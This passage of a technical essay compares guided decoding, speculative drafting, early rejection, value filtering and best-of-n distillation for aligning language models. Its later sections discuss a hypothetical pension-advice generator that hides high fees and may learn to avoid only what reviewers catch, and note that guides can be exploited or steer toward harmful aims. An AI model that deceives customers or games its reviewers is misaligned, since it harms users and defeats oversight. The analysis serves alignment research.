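Sparse guidance doesn't seem to lower answer quality overall. GPT-4o rated answers to general instructions from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model at 7.17 out of 10 without guidance, 7.18 with guidance at every token, and 7.69 with sparse guidance. The officially tuned version scored 7.62. On harmful prompts, sparse guidance scored slightly lower than guidance at every token, 9.34 against 9.56. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model improved from 3.99 to 6.25 on general instructions, still well below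 the 7.37 its tuned version scored.

Some of this improvement comes from how Hu and colleagues trained the guide. When they used ordinary regression, the guide's values barely changed after the first few tokens. Their own loss requires only that the average prediction over a response match the reward. With guidance at every token, this loss raised the reward on general instructions from 3.13 to 5.53 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. But many different sets of prefix values have the same average, so the loss no longer trains the guide specifically to predict V_avg.

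Hu and colleagues also tested smaller guides, using a 4-billion-parameter model to steer Qwen3 generators of 8 and 14 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter model to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They report that the small guides still worked well, and that the best share of guided tokens was often even lower than with guides of equal size. A lower share would make sense if weaker guides make more mistakes, since fewer interventions give those mistakes fewer chances to build up. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, guiding a fifth of the tokens costs about 1.8 times as much as plain decoding, and guiding every token costs 3.9 times as much.

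The method can also be combined with best-of-n, which then needs fewer samples because the individual responses are better. At matched quality on an H200 GPU, the combination cut sampling time from 85 seconds to 9 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 51 to 3 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Hu and colleagues ran these tests with a batch size of one. If this means that plain best-of-n generated its samples one after another, the gain would be smaller on a system that generates them in parallel.

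Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, under the entropy rule, the program never runs the guide when the generator is confident about a harmful or wrong token.

### Drafting with a smaller model

A large generator is slow mainly because it writes one token at a time. It can process a finished passage much faster because it handles all the tokens at once. Speculative decoding, an established way to speed up ordinary generation, uses this difference by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) extend the idea to guided decoding in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*.

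The small model drafts n versions of the next reasoning step. The guide scores each one, and the generator computes how likely it would have been to write it. If q is the small model's probability for a step, the target can be written as

π0(y) · exp(λr(y)) = q(y) · exp(λr(y) + log[π0(y)/q(y)])

so sampling from the small model gives the right distribution if the program adds a correction to each score:

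adjusted score = r(y) + (1/λ) · log[π0(y)/q(y)]

The program then picks a draft with probability proportional to exp(λ · adjusted score), as in soft best-of-n. If that draft's adjusted score is below 0.5, the program discards it, and the generator itself writes n versions of the step.

Suppose λ = 20, as in the experiments, and two drafts score 0.9 and 0.8. The generator is a tenth as likely as the small model to write the first draft, and just as likely as the small model to write the second. The adjusted scores are 0.785 and 0.8, so the program picks the second draft 58% of the time. Without the correction, it would pick the first 88% of the time.

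The correction can also reject good steps. It lowers a correct step's score from 0.9 to 0.44 if the generator is 10,000 times less likely than the small model to write that step. In a 50-token step, an average generator-to-small-model probability ratio of 0.83 per token produces that difference, so unusual wording may be enough to cause it. Geuter and colleagues show an example of such a rejection.

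They tested the method with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafting for a 14-billion-parameter one and a 7-billion-parameter guide, on five sets of mathematics and science problems:

| Method | Candidates per step | Seconds per step | Steps per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 4 | 0.38 | 24.8 | 9.4 |
| Guided drafting | 4 | 0.56 | 26.7 | 15.0 |
| Large model alone | 4 | 0.83 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
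| Small model alone | 16 | 1.01 | 26.1 | 26.4 |
| Guided drafting | 16 | 1.21 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Large model alone | 16 | 1.82 | 24.8 | 45.1 |

All three methods used the same guide and soft best-of-n at each step. With four candidates, drafting took 28% less time per problem than the large model alone. With 16 candidates, it produced 51% more steps per second, and accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms.

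Drafting reduces decoding time but increases the total amount of computation. The large model still has to process every draft, which takes as many operations as generating the same text itself, and producing the drafts adds more. With four candidates and 12% of steps rejected, the method needs about 20% more operations per step than the large model alone. It is therefore most useful when GPUs have spare capacity and less useful on a busy server.

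Geuter and colleagues prove that selecting among n drafts approaches sampling from the reweighted distribution as n grows. But at their settings, with λ = 20 and scores between 0 and 1, the proof guarantees a KL divergence below 0.1 nats only with at least 10¹⁸ drafts, so the case for the method rests on its measured results.

### Abandoning poor candidates early

Plain best-of-n finishes every response, including those that are clearly bad after two sentences. Speculative Rejection, by Sun and colleagues, stops such responses early. It can start with far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length, sometimes thousands, because short responses need little cache memory. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program deletes a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory fills up again.

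The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, the response with the highest final score already had a high score after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below it then would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. In practice, the best response isn't known in advance, so stopping responses early risks discarding it. An ordinary reward model scores prefixes unreliably, but it can still be useful here because responses differ much more after a few hundred tokens than after one. Sun and colleagues expect a value model to do better.

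With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in similar time. Part of this advantage may come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but used a standard library for best-of-n.

GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were more mixed. Averaged over three generators, Speculative Rejection won 66% of comparisons against best-of-120, and best-of-3,840 won 63%. With Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 won 76% and Speculative Rejection won 69%. Gains were smallest for the instruction-tuned Llama 3, whose shorter answers left fewer opportunities to reject responses. Reducing the compute needed for search also makes exploitation of the guide's errors more likely, because a developer who can generate thousands of candidates may go past the point where those errors start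 to lower quality.

### Longer reasoning or a larger generator

A developer could instead use the same computation on the generator. In the 70-billion-parameter case, the computation for best-of-16 would produce 17.6 times as many tokens from the generator alone. For a 500-token answer, that is enough for about 8,300 tokens of reasoning beforehand, or for one plain answer from a generator with 1.2 trillion parameters. The computation for one-pass guidance would be enough for only 50 extra tokens or a generator with 77 billion parameters, so one-pass guidance needs a much smaller benefit to be worthwhile.

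Best-of-16 can be inefficient when a good one-pass guide is available. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, GenARM did better than best-of-16 using about a sixteenth of the computation. Very large samples can be even less efficient. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, Sun and colleagues found that best-of-3,840 won only 53% of comparisons with best-of-120, although it used 32 times as many responses.

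When the guide is several times larger than the generator, switching to a larger generator may be a better use of compute than adding candidates. In timings by Geuter and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model with four candidates per step took 20.7 seconds per problem, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 16 took 26.4 seconds. The larger model has eight times as many parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter guide has to process every candidate in both cases, so each candidate from the larger model requires only about 2.4 times as many operations in total.

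A good guide can sometimes make up for a smaller generator. For example, filtering by GPT-4o brought the smaller Gemma 2 model close to the larger one. But GPT-4o was probably far more expensive to run than either generator, so filtering may not have been cheaper than using the larger model.

Geuter and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, so their results don't show whether the time used to generate and score candidates would have been better used for reasoning. The guide might also help less with thinking switched on, because Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models already check much of their own work. The two options also differ in delay, because a program can generate sixteen candidates in parallel but has to generate 8,300 tokens of reasoning one after another, which takes nearly seven minutes at 20 tokens per second.

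## Should values sit in a separate guide or in the generator's weights?

For a developer who can use either approach, the case for putting preferences in a separate guide rests on four premises: both approaches aim at the same distribution, a guide is easy to change, the generator keeps its abilities when its weights are frozen, and a developer can test a guide on its own.

### The same target, missed in different ways

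The reweighted distribution solves the objective behind RLHF, so a perfectly trained generator and a perfectly guided one would assign the same probability to any given response. In principle, choosing a guide therefore doesn't reduce quality. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as fitting this target directly, which moves the computation for inference from every answer into training. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places best-of-n in the same family of reweighted distributions.

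In practice, neither approach reaches the target. Suppose the target for the note to the neighbour is half friendly notes and half humorous ones. A generator trained on the RLHF objective may end up writing only friendly notes. Its objective is then only KL(π ‖ π*)/λ = 0.69/λ below the maximum, so training does little to recover the humorous ones. Guided decoding would probably keep both kinds, but it goes wrong when the value model misjudges a prefix or the program draws too few responses. Drawing more responses can reduce the second problem for a single important answer, whereas a tuned generator's error remains until someone retrains it.

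These differences don't consistently favour either approach. GenARM and DPO, for example, performed too similarly to tell apart when the guide and generator were the same size. Both approaches aim for the same target, which removes one reason to expect a guide to do worse, but developers still have to measure which comes closer to that target on their task.

### Changing and combining guides

A developer can replace a guide or adjust λ without changing the generator. Several guides can be combined by adding their scores, but Dai and Du note that this works only if the components are accurate and their scales are compatible.

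Suppose one guide has learned to reward clear notes and another to reward polite ones, both in the GenARM format. With preference weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1, the rule for the next token is

π(z | s) ∝ π0(z | s) · π₁(z | s)^(λw₁) · π₂(z | s)^(λw₂)

The clarity guide makes "stop" 20 times as probable as "try", and the politeness guide makes "try" twice as probable as "stop". With λ = 1 and equal weights, the combined guides still favour "stop" by a factor of √20/√2, or about 3.2. The politeness guide needs 81% of the weight to cancel the clarity guide's effect. Rescaling one guide would fix this pair of tokens, but another pair may need a different factor.

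Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train a single guide for all the goals at once. The preference weights are an input to the guide and change some of its parameters:

θ(w) = θ₀ + c · B · M(w) · A

Here θ₀ is a frozen language model, c is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices of the kind used in LoRA. M, a small matrix between them, had two 4-by-4 blocks in the experiments, one shared by all users and one that a linear layer computes from w. At each training step, the program draws random preference weights, calculates the GenARM loss for each goal, and minimises the weighted sum. The guide therefore learns what to do when the goals conflict, which isn't part of training a separate guide for each goal.

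Lin and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with Alpaca-7B as the generator and 11 balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Two reward models scored the answers. In the table, hypervolume measures how good and how varied the available trade-offs are. The last column measures how well the output follows the user's choice of balance, by multiplying each goal's score by the weight the user gave it and averaging over the 11 balances.

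| Method | Hypervolume | Preference-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two DPO-tuned generators, weights averaged | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Two DPO-tuned generators, outputs combined | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| Two separate GenARM guides | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| One PARM guide | 113.4 | 2.59 |

The separate guides reached better trade-offs than the tuned generators but followed the user's weights least closely of all the methods. Part of PARM's lead could come from training, since its guide trained on the data twice and the GenARM guides once. In a second test, with three goals and a 1.1-billion-parameter guide for a 7-billion-parameter generator, both methods trained on the data once, and PARM still led on hypervolume (82.1 to 44.4) and weighted reward (1.42 to 0.93). PARM took 39 seconds for 512 tokens, and GenARM took 48. The 7-billion-parameter guide also worked on a 65-billion-parameter generator, where the weighted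 reward was 3.46 for PARM and 1.81 for GenARM.

So the objection holds for separately trained guides, and the remedy gives up some of the flexibility. A user can move freely among the goals PARM was trained on, but adding a fourth means training the guide again. That still takes much less compute than retraining a 65-billion-parameter generator.

One frozen generator may also not suit every preference. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Merge and Guide* that generators differ in how far a guide can steer them. Their method first averages the weights of several tuned models, in proportions that depend on the user's preferences, and then steers the averaged model with a guide merged in a similar way. The method remains flexible but no longer uses a single frozen generator.

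The same arithmetic can also steer a generator towards harmful aims, because nothing in it depends on what the score rewards.

### Keeping the generator's abilities

Retraining can make a model forget things it learned earlier. Guided decoding avoids this because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but strong guidance can still make the text worse. ARGS produced gibberish in longer answers at a guidance strength that had worked for shorter ones.

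A guide does less damage if it leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged when nothing is wrong. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) describes such a method. A value model estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. The program blocks every token for which this estimate is below a threshold c and keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens the same.

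Suppose the generator gives "stop", "try" and "keep" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the value model gives them safety estimates of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90. With c = 0.5, all three tokens pass the filter and their probabilities stay the same. The usual rule, with λ = 10, would shift the probabilities to 0.47, 0.42 and 0.11, although all three tokens are almost certainly fine. If the estimate for "stop" were 0.4, the filter would block it, raising "try" to 0.6 and "keep" to 0.4.

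The filter also limits how often it interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. Take a prompt for which 90% of unguided responses are safe, and set c = 0.2. With an accurate value model, a response that falls below 0.2 is at that moment at least four times as likely to end badly as to end well. Only 10% of all responses end badly, so at most 2.5% can fall below the threshold and still end well. That is 2.8% of the safe responses. In general, if a share p of responses is safe, the filter interrupts at most this share of them:

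[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p]

This guarantee does not hold with a learned value model, so Einbinder and colleagues set c using a separate sample of safe responses instead. In their tests, the rate of needless interventions stayed close to the chosen limit.

The filter was compared with ARGS, CARDS and Controlled Decoding on generators from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. When the unguided answer was already safe, the other methods made it less helpful and sometimes less safe, while the filter caused no significant loss. The filter's answers were also the most similar to the unguided ones. When the unguided answer was unsafe, the filter did about as well as the other methods.

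A further test added random noise to the value estimates. The filter should tolerate noise well, because scoring a token's safety as 0.7 instead of 0.9 makes no difference when the threshold is 0.5. Under the usual rule with λ = 10, the same mistake cuts the token's weight by a factor of 7.4. The filter's answers were safer than Controlled Decoding's in 14 of 15 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. However, the settings allowed the filter to interrupt 45%, 65% and 85% of the responses that would have been safe on the three datasets, so the test is weak evidence of robustness when interventions are rare.

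Two features of the experiments weaken their support for a separate guide. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the final answers. The value model also reads the generator's internal activations, so it can't be used with another generator without changes. The filter is better suited to requirements, such as safety, than to degrees of quality. It can keep insults out of the note, but it doesn't distinguish a passable note from an excellent one.

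### Testing a guide on its own

A developer can test a guide on pairs of responses with known preferences by counting how often it scores the preferred one higher. Mudgal and colleagues ran this check on their value models and described good performance as "necessary but not sufficient" for reliable use. A guide may do well on a fixed test and still give too high a score to text that only a particular generator writes.

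The remedy is to test the guide on responses it has selected. In the earlier example, where one note in 1,000 is overrated, a random sample of 300 notes has a 26% chance of containing at least one overrated note. If reviewers instead read 300 notes, each chosen by the guide as the best of 100 candidates, they can expect to find about 29 overrated ones.

Much of the objection still holds, because the developer has to repeat the test for every new generator and every large increase in n. But a separate score makes failures easier to diagnose. If a bad response won with a high score, the guide was wrong, and if it won with a low score, the generator produced nothing better. With a tuned generator, reviewers have only the response to examine, unless the developer kept the reward model or can compare the generator with its untuned version.

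### The case for the weights

Anyone who has the generator can run it without the guide. This hardly matters if a company keeps both models on its own servers. But once the generator's weights are public or stolen, the guide offers no protection, because leaving it out takes no skill. Einbinder and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning can damage preferences stored in the weights too, but removing those preferences requires data and a training run.

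Agents raise a different problem. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and proposes deleting a folder. Deleting it would be harmful if it holds the only copy of someone's work. The generator may have learned whether it does an hour earlier, while reading other files. A small guide would have to read and understand the same history to judge the command, and for some actions the consequences won't appear in any text it could read.

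Even an accurate guide can go wrong here if it uses the value definition meant for text. In the earlier choice between tokens a and b, the exact rule gave b a probability of 0.81 because later guidance could steer the response towards the ending worth 4. If b is an action whose outcome depends on the outside world, later guidance can't improve the odds, so the guide should value b at its plain average, which gives it a probability of 0.45. Dai and Du describe the general error, which is that reweighting whole sequences of events also reweights the world's responses towards favourable ones. A guide built that way would make an agent choose risky actions too often.

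Reinforcement learning in the agent's real environment avoids this error, because training can change the agent's actions but not the odds. But a developer can also avoid it by correcting the guide's formula, so the error is more a reason to design the guide carefully than a reason to put values in the weights. The deleted folder is a stronger argument for using the weights, though training helps there only if somebody notices that the folder is gone and the reward reflects it.

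### What guidance gets out of an untuned generator

The other argument for training is that a guide needs good responses to be reasonably likely already. The May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tests how far this limits guidance, since their generators were untuned. The program made 12 attempts to improve each response by rewriting its ending, and the guide had just 0.6 billion parameters. Scores are in per cent, unguided first:

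| Generator | Math500 (competition maths) | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 3.2 | 14.7 → 23.2 | 2.2 → 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6 → 4.2 | 29.9 → 50.6 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.6 → 70.4 | 31.7 → 56.7 | 14.6 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8 → 72.0 | 41.5 → 62.2 | 8.6 → 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.0 → 79.2 | 59.8 → 68.9 | 8.8 → 44.5 |

Guidance improved every score, and some of the gains were very large for a method that changes no weights. It also made the models' pattern of right and wrong answers more like that of their officially tuned versions, raising the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.39. A larger guide made little difference. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Qwen2.5 scored 72.2 on the maths test instead of 72.0 and did worse on coding.

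On maths, though, Mistral and Llama 3 stayed close to zero. A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B helps explain why. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of maths, coding, science questions and general instructions, then compared all four combinations on Math500:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers in the required format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, unguided | 3.5% | 1.7% |
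| Untuned, guided | 31.0% | 2.4% |
| Tuned, unguided | 54.0% | 4.6% |
| Tuned, guided | 72.0% | 15.0% |

Guidance alone made the untuned model present its answers properly nine times as often, but barely increased the number it got right. Tuning alone added 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the two together added 13.3. Fine-tuning only on general instructions gave almost the same result, 13.6% accuracy with guidance, so the maths examples can't be the main reason for the gain. More likely, tuning made complete attempts at a solution common enough for the guide to have good ones to choose from.

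Tuning lowered the guided HumanEval score from 47.6% to about 45.5%. This fits the premise that frozen weights preserve abilities, but the difference is only about three of the 164 problems.

Guidance was also slow. With it, Qwen3 took 128 seconds per question on the tests with definite answers, compared with 12 without it, and 415 seconds on the open-ended tests, compared with 21. For a model that will serve many users, even modest fine-tuning would soon take less compute than guidance.

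### A generator with a bad aim

Suppose a company uses a generator to advise customers on pensions, and flawed training has given it the aim of moving customers into funds with high fees. For a typical question, 20% of its answers contain false claims, 30% are accurate but leave out a large fee, and 50% are sound. The guide can detect false claims but is too weak to detect a missing fee, so it gives the other two kinds of answer the same score.

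Strong guidance eliminates the false claims and rescales the probabilities of the remaining answers, so sound answers rise to 62.5% and answers that omit the fee rise to 37.5%. Total harm falls from 50% to 37.5%, but no value of λ or n lowers it further, and the remaining harm is the kind customers are least likely to notice. The result is much worse if the guide scores answers that omit the fee slightly higher, perhaps because they are shorter and clearer. Best-of-16 then returns such an answer whenever one is among the 16 samples, which happens 99.7% of the time.

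Moving the preference into the weights doesn't solve this by itself. If the company trains the generator with the same guide as its reward model, training targets the same distribution as guided decoding, with answers that leave out the same fees.

Unlike guidance, training on many examples of false claims might teach the generator to stop misleading customers altogether, and then it would mention the fee. But it might equally teach the generator to avoid only statements that a reviewer would catch. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the company couldn't tell from the guide's scores which one the generator had learned. With guided decoding, the company can be certain that the bad aim remains.

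The advantages of a separate guide look rather different in this setting. The frozen weights preserve the generator's skill at persuasion along with everything else, and without the guide, half of the answers are harmful. The guide would get full marks on a test made up of false claims. If a customer complains about a hidden fee, the company can respond the same day by adding a guide that checks for fees. That is an advantage over retraining, but it depends on the complaint, and an agent that could move the money itself might do the damage before anyone complained.

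I expect that whether the preference sits in a separate guide or in the generator's weights matters less here than finding a judge, human or machine, that can spot a missing fee.

### Training the generator to imitate best-of-n

A mixed course uses guidance to produce better responses and then trains the generator to write them unaided. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, developed a version at Google DeepMind. The algorithm builds on the link between a response's rank and its probability under best-of-n, and runs as follows:

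1. A frozen copy of the generator, called the anchor, writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them.
2. Training makes the best of these responses more probable.
3. The generator in training writes a response of its own. Its reward depends on the share of the anchor's responses that it matches or beats, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
4. After a set number of steps, the current generator becomes the new anchor.

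Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the two parts of the loss,

(1 − v) · KL(π_bon ‖ π) + v · KL(π ‖ π_bon)

where π_bon is the best-of-n distribution and v is between 0 and 1. The first part penalises the generator for leaving out responses that best-of-n would return, but on its own it can spread probability too widely. The second part penalises responses that best-of-n would rarely return, but on its own it can make the generator settle on too few kinds of answer, like the one that wrote only friendly notes. In a summarisation test with n = 8, equal weights brought both divergences down, and the summaries ranked about as high as with the second part alone.

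Replacing the anchor makes a small n sufficient because the effects of repeated rounds multiply. With n = 2, the target is best-of-32 after five rounds and best-of-1,024 after ten.

The trained generator saves computation in use because it needs only one draw and no guide. With a 70-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter guide, best-of-32 takes 35 times the computation of plain decoding. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains towards the same distribution with a related method, likewise reports that its trained model takes no more computation to run than the original. Training, however, takes a lot of computation. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the iterative version of BOND as prohibitively demanding in practice and proposes a version that needs less computation.

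Imitating the best samples may also be the wrong training goal if the developer plans to keep using best-of-n, since a generator that gets several attempts can try different approaches. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), training Gemma 2B on the best of 16 solutions improved its best-of-n accuracy on competition maths, but training it to produce a good batch for a guide to choose from improved that accuracy more.

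Training the guide's preferences into the generator's weights also trains in the guide's errors. Sessa and colleagues suggest that using ranks instead of raw scores makes the reward harder to exploit, because an absurdly high score counts no more than a narrow win. Ranking helps with outliers, but a bad response that the guide scores above the good ones still gets the top rank. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that best-of-n remains open to exploitation even when the aim is only to win comparisons.

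Errors in estimating the ranks add to the problem, since best-of-n raises the rank to the power n − 1. Suppose a response outscores 90% of the anchor's responses, but the program estimates 95% from its small sample. The response's target probability is then 1.06 times too high for n = 2, 2.3 times too high for n = 16, and about 30 times too high for n = 64. Small steps limit these random errors because each round estimates the ranks again, but they don't protect against a response that the reward model scores too highly.

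Correcting the guide after it has been used to train the generator doesn't correct the generator, so the developer should keep the generator's original weights and, if the guide turns out to be flawed, retrain from them with a better one. It also makes sense to check the trained generator with a guide that wasn't used in its training, because the old guide will give high scores to the mistakes the generator learned from it.
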